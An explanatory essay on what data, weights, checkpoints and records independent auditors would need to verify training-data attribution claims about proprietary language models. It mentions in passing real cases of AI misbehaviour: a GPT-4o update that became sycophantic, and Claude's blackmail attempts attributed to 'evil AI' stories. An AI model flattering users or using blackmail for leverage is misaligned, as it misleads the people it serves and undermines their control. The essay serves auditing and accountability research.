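# What access independent auditors would need to run training-data attribution on proprietary AI models

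## What does training-data attribution claim, and why would an outsider want to check it?

Training-data attribution (TDA) is a family of techniques for estimating how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. Developers, the companies that train models, can use it to trace a false statement or odd behaviour back to the data behind it. Others have proposed it as a basis for paying the people whose work went into a model. The developer of a proprietary model holds nearly everything the calculation needs, so outsiders have to trust its claims that certain data caused a certain behaviour. An auditor, meaning any independent party that checks a developer's claims, would need access to verify them, and how much access depends on exactly what the developer claimed.

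### How training shapes a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. The corpus is all the data the developer trains it on. Training starts with random weights. The training program runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. It then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would change the loss. An algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradient to make a small change to the weights. The optimizer also keeps running averages of earlier gradients (the optimizer state), so an example's effect on the weights depends partly on the examples before it. This cycle repeats until the developer stops it, and the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. The finished weights contain no record of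 how each example changed them.

Most developers train models in the sequence of stages set out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next word or word-piece across a huge mass of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues on curated pairs of instructions and good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a human rater preferred. Reinforcement learning is a common way of doing this last step. In OpenAI's version, described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training updates the model's weights to make higher-rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For attribution, the corpus includes the data from all these stages,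 from web pages to users' thumbs-up ratings.

### The counterfactual question

Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, frame attribution as a counterfactual question: how would the model behave if its developer had left out certain training examples, or added others? To answer this, a researcher first has to express the behaviour as a number, such as the probability that the model gives a particular reply to a particular prompt. An attribution score is a method's estimate of a training example's effect on that number. The same example can score high for one behaviour and near zero for another.

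Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) define this formally in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*. Suppose the training set holds N examples. Let x be a choice of which to keep, with xᵢ = 1 if example i is kept and xᵢ = −1 if it is left out, and let f(x) be the measured behaviour of a model trained on that choice. An attribution method usually gives each example a score aᵢ and predicts f(x) by the sum a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N. The scores are good if this sum comes close to f(x) for choices of data on which the developer never trained the real model. But the only direct way to learn f(x) is to train a model on x. Karchmer and colleagues mention one project that trained three million small image classifiers to attribute predictions on a single dataset. Nobody can do that with a large language model, so practical methods estimate the effect from gradients, without retraining.

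People often confuse the counterfactual question with the easier question of whether an example was in the corpus, which membership inference tests. A positive result doesn't show whether the example affected the model, since the model might have behaved identically without it. If a corpus holds fifty near-copies of a passage, removing one may change nothing, even though removing all fifty changes a good deal.

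The other approach is to search the corpus for text that resembles the model's output. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment on image classifiers in which similarity search found training pictures that looked more like the test picture than those chosen by a retraining-based method, but was worse at predicting the effect of removing the pictures it found. A developer who publishes a flattering passage from the corpus beside a flattering answer from the model has shown that the two are similar, not that the passage influenced the answer.

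### How researchers grade attribution scores

The standard score for attribution methods is the Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023). In the procedure described in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), researchers draw 100 random subsets of the training data and train a model on each subset several times, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. For a given test query, they predict the model's behaviour for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its examples, and they measure the actual behaviour by averaging over the models retrained on that subset. LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and measured behaviour across the subsets, averaged over many test queries. A value of 1 means that the scores rank the subsets exactly as retraining does, a value near 0 means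 that they don't predict the ranking, and a negative value means that they tend to reverse it.

A low LDS doesn't necessarily mean the attribution scores are bad. Two training runs on the same data give somewhat different models, and this noise pulls LDS towards zero even if the scores are perfect. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that the measured correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of retrainings per subset and λ is the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of data. (The formula is for the ordinary correlation coefficient; the rank version shrinks in much the same way.) The paper's median estimate of λ was 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. At those values, a perfect method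 would score about 0.77 on the image task with five retrainings per subset and about 0.48 with one. On GPT-2, it would score about 0.96 with five and 0.85 with one.

Vary and colleagues show how to estimate the noise and subtract it, which gets the same accuracy with two to five times fewer retrainings. That still takes dozens or hundreds of complete training runs, and they point out that this much computation limits LDS to small models. A developer who quotes a high LDS for its attribution method has almost certainly measured it on a model far smaller than the one it sells, and whether the score carries over to the larger model is a guess.

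A high LDS does not show that attribution scores have the right magnitude, because LDS compares orderings and stays the same if every score is halved. It is also computed from sums of individual scores, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives cases in which such sums lose information about how examples act together.

### An invented example: the flattering model

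Suppose a developer announces that its model's habit of flattering users came mainly from 2,000 preference examples, pairs in which the rater had picked the more flattering answer, and that it has since removed them. The example is invented. It sounds like one finding, but it contains five assertions, and any of them could be false while the others are true:

1. The 2,000 examples existed, as described.
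2. The developer used them to train this model.
3. They caused the habit, so that without them the model would have flattered users noticeably less.
4. Nothing else in the corpus contributed as much.
5. Removal worked: the model trained without them flatters less, and for that reason.

An auditor needs records, rather than attribution scores, to establish whether a text existed and was used in training, because a gradient-based attribution method returns a score for any text it is given, including text that was never in the training data.

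Attribution makes a causal claim, and even a good LDS supports that claim only indirectly. A random half of the corpus will almost always contain close to 1,000 of the 2,000 examples, so the usual test rarely shows what happens when all of them are removed at once. Causes can also overlap. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it, in the company's words, "noticeably more sycophantic" (more prone to flattery and undue agreement). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a real counterpart to the invented 2,000 examples. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal probably amplified the problem. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI thought the combination may have tipped the balance.

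The hardest of the five to establish is whether anything else contributed as much. For flattery, there is real evidence to weigh against the invented claim. The usual suspected cause has been preference data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, and concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

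Yang and colleagues tested this on three openly documented models by measuring flattery on three benchmarks after each training stage. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, the largest jump in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The supervised fine-tuning data also contained the most flattering individual datasets and had 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference data.

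These models are small, with three to eight billion weights, and much of their fine-tuning text came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training, so human preferences may have entered indirectly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public preference datasets. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often, but by margins of only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the researchers consider the source of sycophancy unresolved. In one dataset, however, the margin rose to 23.4 points where the user had made an invalid moral claim. A small, concentrated batch of bad examples in the preference data is therefore quite possible.

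A developer that computed attribution scores only for its preference data would find the worst preference examples but would not learn that the fine-tuning data mattered more. Comparing data sources requires scores, or at least checkpoints, covering all of training. Yang and colleagues say they could not have done their study with only a finished model's weights.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that a developer can find the cause of a behaviour and still have trouble removing it. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the reward signal for that personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. This is decent evidence that the signal caused the habit, although OpenAI reports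 no comparison with a model trained without it. The company removed the signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and still had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to suppress it. If an outsider had noticed fewer goblins in that tool, the reason would have been the instruction, not the changes to training.

The habit had also spread. OpenAI thinks answers rewarded under the Nerdy setting probably ended up in later fine-tuning data, so an attribution method could correctly trace the habit to those examples but miss the reward that produced them.

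Developers sometimes fix a behaviour by adding training examples rather than removing any. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of how Claude Opus 4 had absorbed details from a published paper on an earlier model's misbehaviour. Anthropic trained the model on more examples of the right conduct, which "largely—but not completely—eliminated" the problem. If our invented developer had done the same, a drop in flattery would not be evidence that the 2,000 examples had caused the flattery.

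### Who wants to check, and who gains from which answer

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that auditing allows independent evaluation of developer claims that would otherwise go unverified. It compares this to the car industry, where manufacturers publish fuel-economy figures and a government agency audits them. Safety is the most obvious reason to want the same for attribution. If a company says it has found and removed the cause of a dangerous behaviour, but the cause was elsewhere, regulators and customers may relax about its next model without good reason.

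Cheng and colleagues add legal and commercial reasons. Authors could find out whether their work had influenced a model's output, and auditors could look for the data behind discriminatory answers. A royalty scheme could pay creators in proportion to their influence, much as music-streaming services pay artists. Royalties would also give the developer a motive to misreport the scores. Karchmer and colleagues describe a developer that computes honest scores, then halves them all to halve its bill. LDS would not reveal this, because the scores stay in the same order. The developer could also slightly raise the scores of a few favoured suppliers.

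Developers can also have an incentive to avoid blame, apart from any financial one. Yang and colleagues observe that blaming preference data points towards users and away from the developer's own training choices, while developers tend to profit from the extra engagement that a flattering model brings. Anthropic met a similar suspicion in 2026 when it traced blackmail attempts by Claude to internet text that portrays AI as evil. Leistner (2026) reported this explanation for Euronews in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, and Futurism's *Blame Game* ridiculed it as an attempt to pin the behaviour on the internet at large. Anthropic may well be right, even though the explanation is convenient for it. Developers also have good reason to want accurate attribution, since they cannot repair a model if they misjudge what caused the fault, but that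 does not oblige them to publish what they find.

Cheng and colleagues propose that governments could require developers to let qualified external auditors run attribution queries. An auditor would test the model's answers and get back the training sequences most responsible for them, without having to read the entire corpus. They propose this only for auditors, and think it highly unlikely that any government would force developers to open attribution to the public. They expect most companies to resist public access because the returned examples would expose training data that is commercially valuable and in some cases legally awkward. They list trade secrets and secure access as difficulties for auditor access too. They judge that attribution would do little to reduce the largest risks from AI through public accountability, and would do more by helping researchers understand their models.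 They also note that there is no good way yet to tell how accurate the results would be on a very large model, so an auditor with full query rights could still get a wrong answer.

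## What does an auditor need in order to run each attribution method?

An attribution method needs a model, a measured behaviour and a set of training examples, and the examples are the hardest to do without. An auditor who lacks the weights may get some results from a proxy model trained as a substitute, but Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, treat a missing corpus as the more serious loss because it leaves the auditor with no examples to score. What else the auditor needs depends on the method. Text matching needs only the corpus and the model's answers, while an exact replay of training needs every batch of data in its original order.

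Most methods also need a measure of the behaviour that has a gradient. This is easy when the measure is the probability of one exact reply, but harder for a behaviour like flattery, which can take many forms. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, gives a workable method. The model writes several answers to a prompt that tends to bring out the behaviour, a second model grades how strongly each answer shows it, and the library computes a gradient that favours the high-graded answers. Researchers used this method to trace misaligned behaviour in a fine-tuned model to its training data. Filtering out the data they found reduced the behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a specialised classifier for harmful text. The auditor needs to control the prompts and the grading instructions because the attribution scores depend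 on both.

### Retraining on part of the corpus

The most direct method, called leave-one-out, is to retrain the model without one example and see what changes. Auditors need the corpus as the developer fed it to the model, plus the complete training recipe: the architecture, the training code, the optimizer and its settings, and the sequence of training stages. They do not need the developer's weights, because they train every model from scratch, including the one used for comparison. Scoring N examples takes N + 1 training runs.

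Leave-one-out misses causes that can substitute for each other. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* describes a small case with four groups of training examples, where the behaviour appears if the training set includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Deleting any single group changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives all four a score of zero, but deleting groups 1 and 2 together removes the behaviour.

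Datamodels get around this by training on many random subsets and fitting a regression that predicts the behaviour from which examples were present. Karchmer and colleagues explain that the original version uses the Lasso, a type of regression that pushes most scores to exactly zero. A related method, empirical influence, skips the regression and uses the average result of the runs that included a given example. With random halves of the data, each of the four groups gets the same positive score, which is better than zero. But the scores would be the same if the interchangeable pairs were 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, so the auditor can't use them to determine which pair to delete.

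Because training is partly random, an auditor who retrains must also decide whether the developer's claim is about one model or any model trained the same way. Attribution for one particular model, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) call "single-model" attribution in *MAGIC*, requires the original starting weights, data order and random seeds. For the average model, the auditor can choose new seeds but has to train several models per subset.

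### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the finished weights would shift if one example counted for slightly less in training. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the standard form:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g

Here θ is the model's weights, ε is a small extra weight on the example, and g is the gradient of the example's loss at the finished weights. H, the Hessian, is the curvature: the second derivative of the loss, averaged over all n examples in the corpus. High curvature means that the rest of the data holds the weights firmly in place, so one example can move them only a little. Deleting an example takes away its 1/n share of the average loss, so ε = −1/n, and the weights move by about (1/n)H⁻¹g. Multiplying by q, the gradient of the measured behaviour, converts the change in weights into a change in behaviour:

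change in behaviour ≈ (1/n) · qᵀH⁻¹g

A model with one weight shows where each input enters. Suppose the corpus is the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the model is a single number θ, and its loss on an example z is ½(z − θ)². Training minimises the average loss, so θ settles at the mean, 3. To estimate the effect of deleting the 6, the auditor needs:

- The example and the weights, which together give the gradient: g = θ − z = 3 − 6 = −3.
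- The whole corpus, which gives the curvature. Each example's loss has a second derivative of 1, so the average, H, is 1.
- The size of the corpus, which gives 1/n = 1/3.
- The measured behaviour. Here that is θ itself, so q = 1.

The estimate is 1/3 × 1 × (−3) = −1, so deleting the 6 should move the model from 3 to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The estimate is too small because the formula uses the curvature of all three examples, but only two remain after the deletion.

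The formula underestimates the effect of deleting either of the other numbers by the same proportion. It predicts a move of +0.67 for deleting the 1 and +0.33 for deleting the 2, when the true moves are +1 and +0.5. Every estimate is two-thirds of the true value, so the ranking is correct and LDS, which scores only the ranking, would not detect the error. In this toy model, the estimate for one deletion is (n − 1)/n of the true effect, so the error is negligible in a corpus of a billion examples. The error grows with the size of the deletion, and if the auditor deletes a fifth of the data, the estimate is only four-fifths of the true effect.

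In a language model, the curvature depends on the data and is far too large to write down. A model with 100 billion weights has a Hessian with 10²² entries. EK-FAC, the best-known approximation, treats each layer of the model separately and describes its curvature with two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. The calculation then goes as follows:

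1. Compute q, the gradient of the behaviour. This needs the weights.
2. Estimate H. This needs the weights and a sample of the corpus, which has to be representative, because a skewed sample distorts every score.
3. Compute H⁻¹q. This needs nothing new.
4. Compute g for each training example and multiply it by the result of step 3. This needs the weights and every example the auditor wants to score.

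An auditor can run influence functions without holding the model's weights. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) presents a version that needs only "oracle access", meaning access to a service that returns gradients and products of the Hessian with a chosen vector. An ordinary chat interface returns neither.

The auditor also needs to know what a positive score means, since this varies between papers. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), it means that a training example supported the model's prediction, whereas in *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), a study of small models learning arithmetic, it means that the example made the model worse.

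The formula assumes that training has minimized the loss, but developers stop well before that point and then start another stage with a different loss. Cheng and colleagues consider influence functions fundamentally unsuited to multi-stage training, and note that the method cannot show whether an example mattered more early or late in training. An auditor could apply the formula to one stage at a time, but that would not show whether the model's flattery came mainly from fine-tuning or from preference data.

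TRAK, a related method, replaces the model with a simpler one for which the effect of a deletion has an exact formula. It shrinks every gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, and it reduces noise by averaging results across several trained models or checkpoints. The auditor needs the corpus and at least one set of weights, and more sets help. If the developer supplies gradients already shrunk, the auditor also needs the random matrix, or the seed that generated it, to shrink q in the same way.

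### Checkpoints and optimizer state

Influence functions use gradients at the finished weights, but each example updated the weights the model had at that point in training. TracIn, a method from 2020, accounts for this by using checkpoints saved during training. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the training example's gradient by the gradient of the behaviour and by the learning rate (which controls the size of each update), then adds the results across checkpoints. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on that example also changed the behaviour. The auditor needs the corpus, the checkpoints, the learning rate at each checkpoint and, ideally, a record of when each example was used in training.

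In its basic form, TracIn treats the gradient as if it were the weight update, which is wrong for most language models because they are trained with Adam or a variant of it. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients, called the second moment, and, roughly speaking, divides the gradient by the square root of that average.

Suppose an example produces a gradient of 0.1 on each of two weights, and the stored second moments are 0.0001 and 0.01. Dividing each gradient by the square root of its second moment gives updates proportional to 0.1/0.01 = 10 and 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the first weight moves ten times as far. Suppose also that the behaviour rises with the first weight and falls equally fast with the second. An auditor who has only the gradients would get 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 and conclude that the example had no effect on the behaviour. With the optimizer state, the auditor would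 get 10 − 1 = 9, multiplied by the learning rate.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) found that the largest source of error in methods that follow the course of training was how the methods were configured. It proposes a version of the calculation built for AdamW, an optimizer that language-model developers commonly use. This version requires AdamW's second moments, which are running averages of the squared gradients. Files of finished weights usually leave them out because they aren't needed to run the model, so an auditor should request them specifically.

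SOURCE, the method introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divides the training run into a few segments. An auditor needs at least one checkpoint from each segment, along with the learning rates and the number of steps. SOURCE estimates an example's effect from the step where it was used to the end of training, so it can account for the learning-rate schedule and the example's position in the run. Following every step would take a lot of compute, so SOURCE treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each segment. Unlike influence functions, methods of this type do not assume that training reached a minimum (*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, 2025).

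Publishing a model's weights doesn't meet this requirement. Quirke and colleagues note that outsiders have only the final checkpoint for models such as Llama and Qwen, so they can use SOURCE and exact replay on fine-tuning they have done themselves but not on the original developer's training.

### Replaying the whole training run

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, calculates the influence function exactly for one particular run by working backwards through every update. In this method the "state" of training means everything the optimizer carries from one step to the next. With Adam, that is three numbers per weight: the weight itself, a running average of its gradients and the second moment. The procedure is:

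1. Load the final state and compute how sensitive the measured behaviour is to each number in it.
2. Load the state before the last update and the batch of examples used in that update. Calculate how much each example in the batch affected the behaviour through this update, and add that to the example's score.
3. Use the same update to convert sensitivity to the later state into sensitivity to the earlier one.
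4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the start of training.

Some attribution methods need the training state before every update, which no developer stores. *GUILD* (2026) describes REPLAY, which saves a small number of states and rebuilds the others by rerunning training from the nearest earlier saved state. The rebuilt states have to match the originals, so the auditor needs the exact batches in order, the training code, the random seeds and software that gives the same result every time.

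MAGIC also requires the developer to have trained the model "smoothly", meaning that a small change in an example's weight does not make its estimated effect change drastically. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training routines are not smooth, and that finding a smooth variant can take work. Their workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then exclude all the data before that point. Even full records might not make replay possible if the developer didn't plan for it before training.

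Each behaviour needs its own replay, which takes three to five times as much compute as training, so the auditor has to choose behaviours carefully. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one replay can handle any weighted sum of behaviours. An auditor could average a measure of flattery over a thousand prompts and get attribution scores for that average from one replay. Separate scores for each prompt would take a thousand replays, or fewer with the approximations that Chen and colleagues propose.

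### Similarity and text matching

Similarity methods look for training examples that resemble the model's output. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, sort them by what they compare. Some compare hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally while reading a text, and need the weights but no gradients. Others use a separate embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The simplest count shared words, usually with BM25, a formula used in search engines. An auditor with the corpus and a few of the model's answers can run the last two kinds without the developer's weights.

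Similarity searches do not measure whether training data caused an output. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and found low agreement between gradient methods and each kind of similarity, so if the developer won't allow gradient calculations, an auditor can't use a similarity search as a substitute.

| Method | Corpus | Final weights | Intermediate checkpoints | Optimizer state | Data order and seeds | Training code and settings |
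|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (leave-one-out, datamodels) | Required | Unnecessary | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Required |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | Required | Required | Unnecessary | Helpful | Unnecessary | Helpful |
| TRAK | Required | Required | Helpful | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Helpful |
| TracIn | Required | Helpful | Required | Helpful | Helpful | Required |
| SOURCE | Required | Required | Required | Helpful | Helpful | Required |
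| MAGIC | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Hidden-state similarity | Required | Required | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Word overlap and external embeddings | Required | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |

Checkpoints and optimizer state are helpful for retraining because they let an auditor rerun only the last part of a run. Data order and seeds are also helpful for retraining, but they are required if the claim is about one particular model. For MAGIC, intermediate checkpoints are helpful but not required, because the auditor can rebuild missing ones if the starting state and all the other records survive.

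### The corpus when a model wrote the data

Pretraining uses text that existed before the model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data as it attempts tasks, often inside an environment (software that lets it act and checks what it did). The record of each attempt is called a rollout.

To attribute anything to a rollout, an auditor needs more than its text. The version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization) that Bergson supports weights each answer by how far its reward is above or below the average for its group, so the auditor needs the whole group's rewards to compute the gradient. Suppose the model writes four answers to a prompt and they earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first answer gets a weight of +0.75 and the others get −0.25. If all four had earned 1, the first would have had a weight of zero and no effect on the model, although its text and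 reward were the same.

Those records only support questions about individual rollouts. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update raised a different question: what would the model have been like without the thumbs-up signal? Without that signal, training would have changed the weights differently, and the model would then have written different answers for the next round. A gradient method applied to the saved rollouts takes them as fixed and misses this. To answer the question properly, someone has to run the reinforcement learning again with the signal switched off. For this stage of training, then, the corpus has to include:

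- the prompts and tasks, and the environments in the versions used at the time
- every rollout, with its separate scores from each reward signal and the checkpoint that wrote it
- the rule that combined the signals into one reward
- any model that produced a reward, along with the data that trained it

Even with all this access, there is little evidence that attribution works for reinforcement learning. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* tested only supervised training and leaves open whether its results carry over.

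Much of the fine-tuning text behind the models that Yang and colleagues studied was written by another company's model. With data like this, attribution can trace a flattering habit to one of the generated answers, but finding out why the other model wrote that answer requires its training corpus, and its developer may have no agreement with the auditor. The auditor should at least get a record of which model and version wrote each example, and in response to what prompt.

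### Records that developers may not have kept

**Data order and seeds.** Lee and colleagues compared attribution scores for identical blocks of training text across runs that differed in random seed, batch size or optimizer. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and +0.09. An auditor who has the right corpus but shuffles it differently will get a ranking of individual examples that barely matches the original run's. Deleting an example can also change the batches, since every later example may move up a place and land in a different one. Bergson avoids this by leaving the example where it is and setting its loss to zero.

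Developers remove duplicates and low-quality text before training, so the auditor needs the filtering code and the data from before and after filtering. Suppose a filter found fifty copies of a passage and kept one. Deleting that copy from the filtered data removes the passage from training, but deleting it from the raw data leaves the passage in, because the filter will keep one of the other forty-nine. A developer's claim about what would have happened without a document could refer to either kind of deletion.

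Developers delete checkpoints because they are large. For a model with 100 billion weights, one complete checkpoint, containing the weights and Adam's two running averages, takes about 1.2 terabytes at four bytes per number. If the developer saved only the weights, the checkpoints are enough for the basic form of TracIn, but the auditor cannot restart training exactly to rebuild the deleted checkpoints in between. This is easiest to prevent before training starts, when the developer can still decide what to save.

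### How accurate are the methods with full access?

The best results come from fine-tuning. Ilyas and Engstrom trained Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, on instruction data, then retrained it many times, leaving out a random 1% of the data each time. MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of about 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they left out more data, up to 20%, for the same reason that the toy estimate fell short. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK and EK-FAC because they aim to predict the average over many runs, and the test used one run with fixed seeds. But the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

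Quirke and colleagues ran four methods on the same task, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, with 50 test queries and 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar, a scalable influence method that compresses its gradients, 0.184. Methods that use more of the training record scored higher. An auditor who is refused checkpoints and uses EK-FAC instead therefore loses a lot of accuracy, even with the corpus and the final weights.

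The same group tested MAGIC on a larger model, with seven billion weights, that they had fine-tuned on biosecurity text. Removing the 10% of tokens (words or word-pieces) that MAGIC ranked most influential and retraining raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The hypothetical developer with 2,000 bad preference pairs should have run the same check.

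Other benchmarks ask whether attribution is useful for practical jobs. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tested whether each method ranked the unsafe ones highest. They then made the task harder by adding examples that looked unsafe but contained safe answers, such as refusals. A separate task was to find the training text behind a fact, after the researchers had swapped names (Google for Microsoft, say) so that matching words would not give the answer away. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights:

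| Method | Finding unsafe examples | With safe lookalikes added | Finding the source of a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
| LESS (gradients adjusted for Adam) | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |
| BM25 word matching | not tested | not tested | 0.236 |
| WildGuard classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | not tested |

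The first two columns give the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly 0.01 for a random one. The last column gives the share of the relevant training texts that appeared in the method's top 50. Attribution did far better than chance, but it mistook safe lookalikes for relevant texts much more often than the classifier did. In another test, an 8-billion-weight model fine-tuned on data chosen by LESS scored 60.0% on a general-knowledge exam, while fine-tuning on randomly chosen data gave an average of 60.2%.

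I would give the classifier's better result little weight, because finding unsafe text is a different task from finding what made a model unsafe.

WildGuard would give a toxic passage the same grade whether or not any model had trained on it. Hidden-state similarity has the same weakness, and its lead over EK-FAC on the unsafe-text tasks may only show that it recognises a style well. The benchmark is also partly out of date, because Jiao and colleagues could not run EK-FAC on an 8-billion-weight model, and Quirke and colleagues have since run it on one with 14 billion.

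All of these tests used fine-tuning or a short stretch of training, but a developer's claim may concern the whole run. Lee and colleagues tested a whole run by training a model with 86 million weights from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then running MAGIC over all 30,518 steps. The sensitivities grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, compounding to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth made the scores finite but inaccurate, with an LDS of 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each LDS comes from only 12 retrained subsets, which is too few to exclude a moderate correlation but enough to rule out a value near the 0.98 seen in fine-tuning. A stronger damping setting in the optimizer also failed, because the model then never learned the arithmetic.

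Attribution worked much better over short windows of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million weights and attributed only the next 100 steps. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. Multiplying gradients at a single checkpoint gave an LDS near zero on the same retrained subsets. This gives auditors a strong reason to ask for complete checkpoints, including optimizer state, from around the time a behaviour appeared, along with the batches that followed. Those records are far smaller than the record of a whole run, but they cannot show what the earlier data contributed.

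Claims about groups of data also held up better than claims about single examples. The same types of arithmetic text tended to have the most extreme scores across seeds, batch sizes and optimizers, but the rankings of individual blocks varied. Lee and colleagues then deleted whole types and retrained. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Ranking the four types by how much their deletion hurt performance gave the same order as ranking them by extreme scores, though two rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24. If the pattern holds for larger models, an auditor could check whether a particular dataset caused a behaviour without recovering the exact order of the training data, but a royalty paid to an individual author would depend partly on how the developer shuffled the data.

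## What can an auditor learn with less than full access?

Few auditors will get everything these methods need. In the case of the invented developer that blamed 2,000 preference examples for its model's flattery, what an auditor can still check depends mostly on whether the auditor lacks the model or the corpus.

### The corpus without the model

An auditor who has the corpus but not the weights can train a proxy model on the same data and compute attribution scores on the proxy. Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses for three target models: a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on 5,000 pictures of cats and dogs, a music generator, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,656 Wikipedia passages. For each target, they trained several proxies on the same data and computed TRAK scores on each. They then calculated the LDS by retraining the target, not the proxy, on 50 random subsets of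 the data. One proxy in each group had the same architecture as the target, which shows what an auditor would get by guessing the architecture correctly.

| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same architecture | 1 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | Deeper version | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 | Narrower version | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
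| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| Music generator, 6 layers | Same architecture | 1 | 0.46 |
| Music generator, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Music generator, 6 layers | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | Same architecture | 1 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 |

A proxy model's similarity to the target in design matters more than its similarity in size. TinyResNet has 1.5% of the target's weights but scored twice as high as ResNet-18, which has more than double the target's weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy works if it belongs to the same architecture family as the target, even if the auditor has to guess details such as the number of layers.

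This seems too generous given the paper's own results. ResNet-18 is in the same broad family as ResNet-9 but did worse than a plain convolutional network from outside that family. Adding three layers to the music generator cut its LDS by more than a third. Commercial developers often disclose little about a model beyond its family, and an auditor who knows only that could easily choose a stand-in that does poorly, as ResNet-18 did.

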